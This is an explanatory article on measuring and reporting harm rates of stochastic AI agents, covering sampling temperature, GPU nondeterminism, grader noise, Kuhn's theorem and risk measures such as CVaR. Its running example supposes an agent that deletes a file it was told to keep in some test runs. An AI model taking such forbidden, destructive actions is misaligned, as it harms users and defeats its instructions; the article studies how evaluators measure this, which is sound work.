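# Sampling, reporting and comparing stochastic AI policies in safety evaluation

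## What is a stochastic AI policy, and where does its randomness come from?

A stochastic AI policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action an AI system can take in each situation it can meet. A deterministic policy gives exactly one action for each situation. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. Most systems built on large language models follow stochastic policies, because the software around the model usually picks each piece of output by a weighted random draw. Such a system can behave well the first time it receives an instruction and cause harm the second time. A safety evaluation, which tests a system for unwanted behaviour, therefore has to estimate probabilities from a sample of its behaviour.

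Suppose a company tests an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software tools. The testers instruct it to free up space on a disk but keep one named file. They run the agent 100 times, letting it work until it stops and restoring the disk between runs. The file survives in 98 runs, and the agent deletes it in the other 2.

A task is the set-up that testers repeat. A run, which some authors call an episode or rollout, is one complete pass through the task, from the first input to the last action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines the trajectory of a run as a single sequence: the starting context, the model's first response, the tool's reply, the model's second response, and so on to the end. The harm rate is the probability that a run contains the unwanted behaviour, under stated test conditions and a stated scoring method.

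The 2% figure is an estimate of a harm rate, and the exact quantity it is meant to estimate is called the estimand. The estimand could be the probability of deletion on this one disk with this wording of the instruction. It could also be the average probability over all the clean-up jobs that customers will give the agent, but 100 runs on a single disk provide little evidence about that average.

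Even for the narrower estimand, 2% is a rough figure. Score each run 1 if the agent deletes the file and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is $p$, one score has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent scores has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error of a proportion, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

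Nobody knows the true $p$, so evaluators put in the observed rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{100}} = 0.014$$

The standard error is 1.4 percentage points on an estimate of 2%, and four times as many runs would halve it to 0.7 points. If the true rate is 2%, a second batch of 100 runs has a 13% chance of showing no deletions. The usual rule of thumb, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a 95% interval from −0.7% to 4.7%. A rate cannot be negative, so the rule is unreliable for counts this small. An exact interval from the binomial distribution runs from about 0.2% to 7%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which depends on what varied between them.

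### How a language model makes a policy

A language model takes in a text, its context, and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The scores depend on the context and on the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four candidates for its next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. (In a real system each of these would take several tokens.) The raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax turns each score $z_i$ into a probability:

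$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the weights. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest score, and a high one spreads it out:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

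The decoder, the part of the software that selects tokens, then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the first candidate, a number from there to 0.839 the second, a number from there to 0.981 the third, and any higher number selects the denial. If a wrongful denial counts as the harm and this single draw determines the outcome, the agent has a harm rate of 1.9%, close to that of the agent with the disk. With the same weights, the rate is 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and 7.9% at temperature 2. Temperature is therefore part of the policy, as are top-k and top-p, two settings that remove the least likely tokens before the draw and can reduce a rare token's probability to exactly zero. A harm rate reported for "the model" without its decoder settings does not fully specify the estimand.

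The decoder appends the selected token to the context, the model computes new scores for the longer context, and the cycle repeats. When the output is complete, the surrounding software parses it, perhaps as a tool call such as a command to delete a folder. The tool runs, its result is added to the context, and the model starts on the next step. The probability of a token sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from everything before it. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two different actions can be only a few tokens apart, such as a database query for customers whose status is "active" and one for customers who are "active" or "pending". Two commands to clean up a disk can also differ by only a few tokens and have very different effects on a file.

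### Token sampling and numerical effects

Randomness enters a run at several points and at different intervals. The right-hand column of the table largely follows the control strategies that Hydari and Iqbal list.

| Source | When a new draw comes | What can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Every token | A fixed seed, or greedy decoding |
| Batching and hardware | Every pass through the model | Special numerical routines on fixed hardware |
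| Tools and environment | Every tool call | Snapshots and recorded tool results |
| Routing and fallback | Every request | One pinned model, with fallback off |
| Automated grader | Every verdict | A programmed check in place of a model |
| Training run | Once, before all testing | Use of a single set of weights |

Token sampling is the easiest source of randomness to control. The random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. If the seed, weights, context and arithmetic are all fixed, a sampled run repeats exactly. Exact repeats are useful for debugging, but they don't help estimate a rate because each one is a copy of the same run.

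The other way to remove the random draw is to set the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so implementations treat this setting as a special case and always select the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. In theory this makes the policy deterministic, but in practice the outputs still vary because of the arithmetic used to compute the scores.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the sum. In ordinary double precision, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ is 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ is 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to score the candidates for each next token. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the same request can share its batch with different requests each time, and how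 the routines on graphics processors (GPUs) change their order of addition with the size of the batch, so the scores differ slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a slight difference is enough to swap them, and the model then generates every later token from a different context.

A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He sampled 1,000 completions at temperature 0 from Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". He got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

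He then replaced the routines that add numbers with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after some improvement.

Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads inside the GPU. Horace He argues that this is mostly wrong for language models in use, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns the same bits every time. On his account, the server is deterministic given all the requests it is handling, but the load from other users varies, and no single user can see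 or control it. Batch-invariant routines removed the variation completely, which is good evidence for his account, at least on his set-up.

His test counted differences in text, though, and most of those would be harmless. Yuan and colleagues measured how numerical effects change scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the common 16-bit format BF16, accuracy on the mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across configurations. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so this is about three problems. On a test with 500 problems, the same model varied by about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, this model's variation on AIME'24 disappeared.

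Agents take many steps, which gives small differences between runs more chances to grow. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks. At temperature 0, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks over ten repeats with identical settings. In one pair of runs on the same task, the model produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Some of this spread may come from the tools rather than from arithmetic, and the experiment does not separate the two. Either way, an evaluator cannot be sure from a single run at temperature 0 what the agent will do next time.

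*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines' routines still give different results on different GPU architectures, and presents a method for producing bit-identical output across them. But such methods are not yet the default, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that tools including evaluation set-ups and automated graders still assume greedy decoding is reproducible.

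Numerical effects persist above temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats them as a shift in the token probabilities themselves. Greedy decoding removes the deliberate random draw but makes the output most sensitive to these effects. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one configuration, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The chance of choosing "know" would fall by about three points under ordinary sampling at temperature 1, but it falls from 100% to zero under greedy decoding.

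Evaluators cannot change the temperature of some recent models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that a request to Claude Opus 5 with a non-default temperature returns an error, as it already did on Claude Opus 4.7.

### Tools, environment and fallback models

An agent that takes the same action twice can get different results because a web page has changed, a database has a new row, or a command has timed out and the software has retried it. Hydari and Iqbal add a less visible cause, which is that systems that retrieve documents or keep a memory may assemble a different context for the "same" request, so the model call is not a true repeat. Testers can remove much of this variation by using disk snapshots and recorded tool results. The estimand is then the harm rate in one frozen environment, which will miss a deletion that happens only after a time-out.

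The model can also change in the middle of a task. Claude Opus 5 has classifiers that screen for cybersecurity misuse, and according to Anthropic, a request they refuse can fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 if the developer has turned that option on. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a similar arrangement for the newer model, with a biology classifier as well. A harm rate measured through such a service is a weighted average. For example, if the main model handles 90% of runs alone and deletes the file in 1% of them, and the fallback deletes it in 11% of the rest, the overall rate is 2%. That average would hide the fallback's higher rate, and it would change whenever the share of refused requests changed. Testers can separate the two models' rates by logging which model produced each response.

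Unset options cause a related problem that involves no randomness. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and a request that omits it runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 but at medium effort on Claude Opus 5.5.

### The grader

Evaluators need a way to decide whether each run contains the harm. If the harm is a deleted file, a short program can check the disk. For harms such as dangerous advice or deception, evaluators often use a second language model as a grader, and the grader's policy is also stochastic.

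Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code called the grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider's default temperature of 1.0 applied. Items near the boundary between pass and fail changed verdict between identical runs, with up to about 50% disagreement on a single item over 20 runs. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still changed verdict between calls, across 690 calls to two providers. These results show that a published pass or fail can depend on a setting left at its default. However, this is a short preprint by one author, and seven borderline items cannot show how often verdicts flip across a whole evaluation.

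The size of the effect fits with other work on graders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. For models that score essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores to the sampling temperature, depending on the grader, but each grader's average severity barely changed with temperature. Repeated grading therefore averages out the noise but leaves the bias, which can be the larger problem for rare harms. If the true harm rate is 2% and a grader catches 90% of harmful runs but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the expected reported rate is 2.8%, and about a third of the flagged runs are false alarms.

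### The training run

The weights themselves come from a partly random process. Training usually starts from random weights and takes its data in random order, and some methods add more randomness, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Fixing the seed may not be enough to make training repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab notes that FlashAttention backward, a common operation in training, can add numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish, so the explanation from parallel threads does apply to this operation.

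A developer who trained the disk agent again from the same recipe could get a model that deletes the file in 1% or 5% of runs. All 100 runs of the test use the same weights, so their standard error of 1.4 points does not include this variation, and 10,000 more runs with those weights would not change that. A company that plans to release exactly these weights can ignore the variation, but a claim that a training method produces agents with a harm rate of 2% requires evidence from several training runs.

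## When do two descriptions give the same policy?

A training run draws its randomness once, before testing, whereas token sampling draws again at every token. Observing 2 deletions in 100 runs doesn't show which kind of draw caused them. The company's software might start each run by picking one of fifty fixed agents, including one that always deletes the file. A single agent could also produce this result if it reaches one risky step and deletes the file there with a probability of 2%.

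*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) distinguishes two ways an agent can randomise. In step-by-step randomisation, the policy gives each state a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws from it every time it acts. In a mixture over policies, the agent draws one deterministic policy from a probability distribution at the start and follows it to the end. Game theorists call the first a behaviour strategy and the second a mixed strategy.

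Bowling and Veloso use the step-by-step form, partly because it is compact. With $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states, it takes $|A||S|$ numbers, while a full mixture takes one for each of the $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. For 2 actions and 20 states, that is 40 numbers compared with more than a million. Bowling and Veloso also find it artificial for an agent that is still learning to commit to one deterministic policy at the start.

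### Kuhn's theorem

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if an agent has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it has observed and done, then every mixture over policies has an equivalent step-by-step policy, and vice versa. The two give every possible run the same probability, whatever the environment or other agents do. If a policy is drawn from the mixture separately for each run, nobody can tell the two apart by watching runs.

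To build the step-by-step policy, let $w(d)$ be the weight that the mixture puts on the deterministic policy $d$. Let $h$ be a history, everything the agent has observed and done up to some decision. A policy reaches $h$ if it would have taken every action that the agent took in $h$. The probability of action $a$ at $h$ is then

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \frac{\text{total weight on policies that reach } h \text{ and choose } a}{\text{total weight on policies that reach } h}$$

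This is Bayes' rule. The agent's past actions are evidence about which policy was drawn, and the formula gives the probability, given those actions, that the drawn policy chooses $a$ at $h$. If no policy in the mixture reaches $h$, the action probabilities there can be anything.

Suppose the disk agent makes two decisions. It can back up the folder or not, and then it can delete either the whole folder or only the temporary files in it. The named file is gone for good only if the agent deletes the folder without a backup. The software draws one of three policies at the start of each run:

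| Policy | Weight | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | Back up | Delete temporary files |
| Hasty | 0.08 | No backup | Delete temporary files |
| Reckless | 0.02 | No backup | Delete whole folder |

All three policies reach the first decision, so the step-by-step agent skips the backup with probability 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. Only Hasty and Reckless reach the second decision without a backup, so the agent deletes the folder at that point with probability 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. It never deletes the folder after a backup, because only Careful reaches that point. The probability of losing the file is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, as in the mixture, and the other two possible runs keep their probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08.

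The same thing happens in runs of any length. Write $W(h)$ for the total weight on policies that reach $h$. The policies that reach $h_1$ and choose the action taken there are exactly the policies that reach the next history, $h_2$, so each numerator is the next denominator. Over a run with $n$ decisions, everything cancels except the last term:

$$\frac{W(h_2)}{W(h_1)} \times \frac{W(h_3)}{W(h_2)} \times \cdots \times \frac{W(h_{n+1})}{W(h_n)} = W(h_{n+1})$$

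$W(h_1)$ is 1, since every policy reaches the start. This leaves the weight on policies that would take all the actions in the run, which equals the probability that the mixture gives to those actions. Chance events in the environment multiply both sides by the same amount.

The cancellation needs perfect recall, because $h_2$ has to contain $h_1$ and the action taken there. Suppose that at the second decision the agent no longer has a record of whether it made a backup. It must then delete the folder with the same probability $q$ in both cases. To match the mixture, $0.90q$ would have to equal 0 and $0.10q$ would have to equal 0.02, which is impossible. Setting $q$ to 0.2 keeps the 2% chance of losing the file, but the agent then deletes a backed-up folder in 18% of runs, which the mixture never does. The mixture can still be carried out without this record, since none of its three policies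 needs information at the second step about what happened at the first.

Applying the original weights at every step, without reweighting, would make the agent delete the folder with probability 0.02 whether or not it had a backup. The chance of losing the file would then be 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%, a tenth of the correct figure. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) proves that this kind of averaging does not in general preserve expected payoffs when a game has several states or the strategies use memory. It does preserve them when players repeat a one-state game with memoryless strategies.

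The reweighted policy may also need more memory than any policy in the mixture. For example, an agent might draw "always A" or "always B" with equal probability. Neither policy needs memory, but the reweighted policy has to choose at random the first time and then remember and repeat that choice. Zhu and Lin show that a mixture over strategies with a fixed length of memory may have no equivalent single strategy with any fixed length of memory. They mention transformers, the networks behind most language models, as one way to implement fixed-memory strategies.

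Converting a step-by-step policy into a mixture is simpler. The agent makes all its random draws in advance, one for every history it could encounter, and writes the results in a list. Each possible list is a deterministic policy, and its weight is the product of the probabilities of its entries. For the disk agent this gives four policies, with weights 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. The policy with weight 0.18 makes a backup but would have deleted the folder if it had not made one. The original mixture did not contain this policy, but both mixtures produce the same runs with the same probabilities, so an evaluator cannot tell from runs alone which mixture an agent is using.

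This direction needs less than perfect recall. The list has one entry per situation, so it works whenever no situation occurs twice in the same run. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, note that Kuhn included this requirement in his definition of a game. He grouped the moves that a player cannot tell apart into information sets, and did not allow two moves from one set to occur in the same play.

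### What forgetting breaks

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) proves a version of Kuhn's result for agents with perfect recall and gives a counterexample for agents without it. In the counterexample, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and chooses whether to do A. It then forgets the result and, knowing only whether it did A, chooses whether to do B. At the start, the agent draws one of two policies with equal probability. Under the first, it does A only after heads, and does B only if it did A. Under the second, it always does A and never does B.

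After heads, both policies do A, and only the first goes on to do B. A step-by-step agent that copies this must do A for certain after heads and then do B half of the time. After tails, only the second policy does A, so the agent must do A half of the time. But it has forgotten the coin, so it will again follow A with B half of the time:

| Coin | First choice | Second choice | Mixture | Step by step |
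|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads | A | not B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails | A | B | 0 | 1/8 |
| Tails | A | not B | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Tails | not A | not B | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The combination of tails, A and B never occurs under the mixture, but occurs in one run in eight under the step-by-step policy. No other step-by-step probabilities would match the mixture, because any that rule out this combination change how often another occurs. The initial draw links the mixture's first choice to its second, a link that a forgetful agent otherwise lacks.

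Hammond and colleagues also describe a game in which this link determines whether a Nash equilibrium exists, meaning a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. One agent makes two yes-or-no choices, the second without seeing the first, and scores −2 whenever they differ. If it can use a mixture, the game has an equilibrium in which it draws "yes to both" or "no to both" with equal probability. If it instead randomises separately at each choice, it can keep its opponent indifferent only if the two probabilities of "yes" add up to 1. The choices then differ in at least half of all runs, and the game has no equilibrium.

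Forgetting can also favour step-by-step randomisation. The standard example is the absent-minded driver from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver is on a road with two exits that look the same, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

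There are only two deterministic policies, because the driver has to treat both exits alike. Always leaving pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. A mixture over the two pays something in between, so no mixture pays more than 1. Now let the driver make a new random draw at each exit and continue with probability $p$. He leaves at the second exit with probability $p(1-p)$ and passes both with probability $p^2$, so his expected payoff is

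$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. At that value, the driver leaves at the second exit in two trips out of nine, which no mixture can make him do. The list of advance draws fails here because it has one entry for both exits.

Economists have argued mainly about a different feature of the example, which is that the driver might want to change his plan although he has learned nothing new. Suppose he plans to continue at every exit, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he might think it equally likely to be the first or the second, and conclude that leaving now is worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Piccione and Rubinstein saw an inconsistency in this. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver's considerations do differ when planning and when at an exit, but that there is no paradox. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver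 Paradox*, Gilboa argued that one can and should formulate decision problems so that no information set contains two decisions on the same path.

This dispute is about what the driver should believe at an exit. It does not affect the comparison of 4/3 with 1, which applies before he sets out. Gilboa's proposal is also harder to apply to software than to people. If a language model receives the same context at two points in a run, it computes the same probabilities at both, no matter how an analyst draws the decision tree.

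The gap can grow with the length of the run. The forum post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* describes an agent that moves between two states it cannot tell apart. In each state, one action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses $R$ and leaves it where it is. The action that earns $R$ in one state loses $R$ in the other. An agent that always takes the same action therefore loses $R$ on every turn, except perhaps the first, and so does any mixture over such agents. An agent that chooses at random on every turn averages 0. An agent that can remember its last action can alternate between the two actions and earn $R$ on every turn after at most one mistake.

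### When do AI agents lack perfect recall?

An agent built on a language model remembers only what its context contains. It has perfect recall if the context at each decision includes everything it has observed and done. Many short tasks meet this condition.

Long tasks often don't keep the full history in context. When the context fills up, the surrounding software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Like the disk agent, an agent that has lost the message about its backup must use one probability $q$ for two cases. If its shortened context is the same at two different points in the task, it also can't tell those points apart, like the driver.

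The answer is less obvious for agents that start every session with an empty memory, because it depends on what counts as a run. Such an agent may remember everything within a session. But if an evaluator treats a week of sessions as a single run, and the agent gets the same request with the same context on Monday and on Thursday, it faces the same decision twice in one run without remembering the first time.

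The same problem can arise at a single moment when an agent has identical copies. Suppose two copies receive the same alert and exactly one should restart a server, but neither can tell which copy it is. If one shared draw determines what both copies do, either both restart the server or neither does. If each copy makes its own draw and restarts it with probability 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one does.

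The way software handles the random seed can move an agent from one description to the other, even if the model and its temperature stay the same. Suppose the software picks a random seed at the start of a run and lets the generator continue through all later requests. The generator is at a different point in its sequence at each request, so two identical contexts can lead to different actions, and the driver with $p = 2/3$ still has an expected payoff of 4/3. If the software instead sends the same seed with every request, the generator starts over each time, and identical contexts give identical outputs, apart from numerical effects. The driver is then a mixture over two deterministic policies, and his expected payoff falls to 2/3.

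### Matching expected totals instead of runs

Reinforcement learning has an equivalence that asks for less. Its usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is memoryless if its action probabilities also depend only on the current state. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times that it takes each action in each state during a run:

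$$\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}(S_t = s,\ A_t = a)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. A discount factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later steps less weight, and at $\gamma = 1$ the formula is a plain count.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any policy, however it uses its memory, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. When there are finitely many states and actions, its probabilities are

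$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}$$

This resembles Kuhn's formula, with expected visits to a state replacing the weight on policies that reach a history. It works because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Expected visits to a state therefore come only from runs that start there and from earlier visits to states that lead there. The memoryless policy divides the visits to each state among the actions in the same proportions as the original, so its expected visits satisfy the same balance equations. With finitely many states and $\gamma$ below 1, these equations have only one solution.

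If each action $a$ in each state $s$ adds a fixed amount $c(s,a)$ to a total, such as the number of files deleted, the expected total for a run is $\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. The two policies therefore have the same expected value for every total of this kind.

Two policies with the same undiscounted occupancy measure can still produce different distributions of runs. Laroche and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, one that continues the run and one that ends it. One policy counts its steps, continues a fixed number of times and then stops. If it continues nine times, every run has 10 steps. The memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure stops with probability 1/10 at every step. Its runs also average 10 steps, but a tenth of them end at the first step and about 12% last more than 20 steps. Any safety measure that depends on whole runs can therefore differ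 between the two policies.

Laroche and colleagues show that the memoryless policy can produce every sequence of states and actions that the original can. The original cannot always produce every sequence that the memoryless policy can, as the example shows. The match also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the memoryless policy in the example stops with probability 5.9% at each step, so its runs average about 17 steps. It matches the discounted count, which differs from the number of steps observed in a run.

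The theorem requires the occupancy measure to be σ-finite, meaning that one can divide the states and actions into a countable number of pieces with finite expected visits to each. A discount factor below 1 guarantees this. Without discounting, this holds if every deterministic memoryless policy has finite expected visits in total. The policy must also reset its memory at the start of each run. For an agent that learns from one run to the next, Laroche and colleagues treat the policies it used in the recorded runs as a uniform mixture. The theorem then applies to that mixture but not to the learning agent.

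For AI agents, the hardest condition to meet is that the memoryless policy must see the state. On the absent-minded driver's road, the state includes which exit he is at. A memoryless policy that could see this would leave at the second exit every time and earn 4. An agent on a real computer rarely sees the whole state, so it may be unable to follow the matching policy even though one can be defined. An analyst can meet the condition by including the full history in the state, but the policy is then no longer memoryless in any useful sense.

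### How many deterministic policies does a mixture need?

A mixture over every deterministic policy can be enormous, as Bowling and Veloso pointed out, but a small mixture is enough if only a few expected totals matter. In *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) proved that for any policy and any $d$ expected totals, some mixture over at most $d+1$ deterministic memoryless policies has the same totals. An evaluator who cares about the expected number of deleted files and the expected number of commands has $d = 2$, so three policies are enough. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau believe the result is new even for a single total.

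This holds because the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set whose corners belong to deterministic memoryless policies. Fixing $d$ totals imposes $d$ linear conditions, and some occupancy measure that meets them is a weighted average of at most $d+1$ corners. The weights are the probabilities that the initial draw picks each corner's policy.

The rewards or costs must be bounded, the process must be uniformly absorbing, and the states and actions must meet some technical conditions. A process is absorbing if, under every policy, it reaches a set of states where no more rewards or costs accrue, and does so in finite expected time. "Uniformly" means that the contribution of late steps shrinks to zero at a common rate across all policies. The one-state example is not absorbing, because the policy that always continues never finishes. The only deterministic memoryless policies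 in that example stop after one step or never stop, and no mixture of them averages 10 steps.

A limit on the number of steps removes the problem if the state includes the number of steps taken so far. A single deterministic policy can then stop after exactly 10 steps, and averaging 9.5 steps takes an equal mixture of a policy that stops after 9 and a policy that stops after 10.

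## Which safety conclusions depend on how the randomness is arranged?

Two policies can both average 10 steps per run even if one always takes exactly 10 and the other sometimes takes more than 20. Both would meet a 10-step limit on average length, but only the first would meet a 20-step limit on every run. Whether the arrangement of the randomness matters therefore depends on what the evaluator measures.

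If two descriptions give every run the same probability, then any measure computed from those probabilities has the same value under both. Write $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the two distributions over runs and $m$ for the measure:

$$D_1 = D_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m(D_1) = m(D_2)$$

This invariance rule covers the harm rate, the average length of a run and the chance of more than three deletions in a run. Research on financial risk uses a version of the rule for single numbers, such as losses. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, call a risk measure law invariant if it gives the same value to any two random quantities with the same distribution. The expected number of harms depends on less than the full distribution, since the occupancy measure alone determines it. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reserves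 the term "risk-sensitive" for measures that depend on more than the mean.

| What two descriptions have in common | What must then be equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count of each action in each state | Expected harms per run | Harm rate; average harm in the worst 1% of runs |
| Probability of every single run | Harm rate and all other figures for single runs | Chance that any of 1,000 copies causes harm |
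| Joint probability of the runs of all copies | Every figure for the whole group of copies | Share of unsafe policies in the mixture |

The disk agent illustrates the last column. Its harm rate is 2% whether the software picks one of fifty fixed agents for each run or always uses the same agent, which acts randomly. But the worst agent's harm rate is 100% in the first case and 2% in the second. The difference matters in practice only if someone keeps the same agent for more than one run.

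The numbers in the three examples below are worked arithmetic and do not come from a published test.

### Ten steps with a 1% chance of harm at each

An agent takes ten steps, and at each step it has a 1% chance of doing something harmful. A harmful step doesn't change what the agent meets next. With a shared draw, the software makes one random choice at the start, so 1% of runs contain ten harmful steps and the rest contain none. With fresh draws, it makes a new choice at every step, and the probability of at least one harm is

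$$1 - 0.99^{10} = 9.6\%$$

The expected number of harms is 0.1 in both cases. An evaluator who reports the share of runs with any harm would prefer the shared draw, since it has about a tenth as many harmful runs. But those runs have about ten times as many harms on average.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the worst runs are. It is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, define it for returns, where low values are bad. For a loss $L$, where high values are bad, the same definition reads

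$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_u(L)\,du$$

Here $q_u(L)$ is the $u$-quantile, the smallest value that $L$ stays at or below with probability at least $u$.

With the shared draw, the worst 1% of runs are exactly the harmful ones, so the CVaR at 1% is 10 harms. With fresh draws, the worst 1% consists of the 0.43% of runs with two or more harms and another 0.57% with a single harm, so the CVaR is 1.44 harms.

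| Measure | Shared draw | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Runs with any harm | 1% | 9.6% |
| 95th percentile of harms | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of runs | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 2 | 1.09 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of runs | 10 | 1.44 |

The harm rate and the CVaR at 1% rank the policies in opposite orders. The CVaR at 10% is 0.1/0.1 = 1 for both policies, because the worst tenth of each policy's runs includes all its harmful ones. The 95th percentile, known in finance as value at risk, favours the shared draw because it doesn't measure how bad the runs beyond it are.

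The right measure depends on the harm. If the agent leaks a confidential file, the first leak may do all the damage, so the harm rate is the natural choice. If each harmful step destroys another backup, ten such steps in one run could be far worse than one in each of ten runs.

These two policies are different but have the same occupancy measure, so the invariance rule doesn't apply. By Kuhn's theorem, each can also be described in the other way. Knowing that a system "randomises once" is therefore not enough to determine which column of the table applies.

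Some definitions of CVaR break down when the loss is a count. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, define it as the average of all losses at or above a percentile. As Luo and colleagues note, this kind of formula is for continuous distributions, and harm counts are not continuous. With the shared draw, exactly 99% of runs have no harm, so the 99th percentile is 0 and the average of everything at or above it is 0.1. With fresh draws, the percentile is 1 and the average is 1.05. The shortcut thus reverses the ranking. Another formula, which Santara and colleagues also give, handles ties correctly:

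$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

It gives 10 and 1.44, as before.

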